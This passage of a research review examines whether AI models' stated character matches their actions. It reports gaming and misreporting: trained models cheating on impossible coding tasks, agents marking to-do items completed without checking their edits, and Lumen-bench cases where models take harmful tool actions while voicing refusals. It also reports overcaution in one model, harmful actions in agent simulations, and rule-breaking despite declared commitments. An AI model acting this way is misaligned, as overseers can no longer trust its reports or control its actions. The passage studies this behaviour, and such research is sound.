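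The three models where the training worked best described themselves as more risk-averse and also chose the intended option more often. The two Qwen models kept this preference when the researchers changed the format of the test, including when the model had to act through a software tool. With the best of 12 constitutions, they made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion.

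Character training can therefore change choices as well as words. But the money was imaginary, and the constitutions specified how to value it, so the models were applying a rule they had been taught. Dhoot and colleagues also didn't count risk-averse phrases in ordinary replies.

A preference that shows up in one kind of choice may not extend to other behavior. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on constitutions with five rules, including avoiding harm, never gaming an evaluation and preferring certain cheeses. After training, the models almost always chose the preferred cheeses. But in a simulation where an AI agent can take harmful actions, two of the three trained versions took them somewhat more often than the original model, and the third about as often. The trained models cheated less than the original on short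 written tasks that invited cheating, but about as often on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

Other studies compare words and actions without any character training. *Lumen-bench* (2026) gave models harmful requests along with software tools. A judge model assigned a single label, such as compliance or a gap between words and actions, to each of the 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. It labeled 8.6% as combining a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. Someone reading only the text of these replies could have mistaken them for safe refusals. The rate was about 1% for GPT-4.1 and 50% for Llama 4 Scout.

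*Soei* (2026) analyzed records of real coding sessions in which agents marked 322 to-do items as completed after editing code. In 57.8% of these cases, they had not checked the edit first. The study also shows that actions can be as hard to count as phrases. Its first classifier found no check in 42.1% of all editing episodes, but a version that recognized more kinds of checks lowered this figure to 25.1%.

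Sometimes a model's stated commitments vary too little between runs to predict when it will break a rule. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models declared a strong or absolute commitment to a rule in every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs.

Other results suggest that a model's words do carry information. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined comments that three models made about their own reasoning on difficult math and science questions. Steps that a model commented on positively, for example with "Looks good", were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps with uncertain comments and 45.6% for steps with negative ones. These comments come from the models' reasoning, though, and training on human preferences may affect the phrases in a final answer differently.

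Stated confidence can also predict what a model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models could decline to answer a question, and their stated confidence helped predict when they would, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities the models gave to their answers. Stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones.

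In people too, careful wording is an imperfect guide to careful action. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) asked people how they would respond to situations such as a disputed claim about a restaurant, and measured their word use separately from the checks they planned. More reflective people planned more targeted checks, such as phoning the restaurant, but they didn't simply use more of the words associated with complex thinking. The researchers suggest that someone who has decided how to check a claim has less need to deliberate in words. If models are similar, one that becomes more careful might use fewer careful phrases, and counting those phrases alone would wrongly suggest that it had become less careful.
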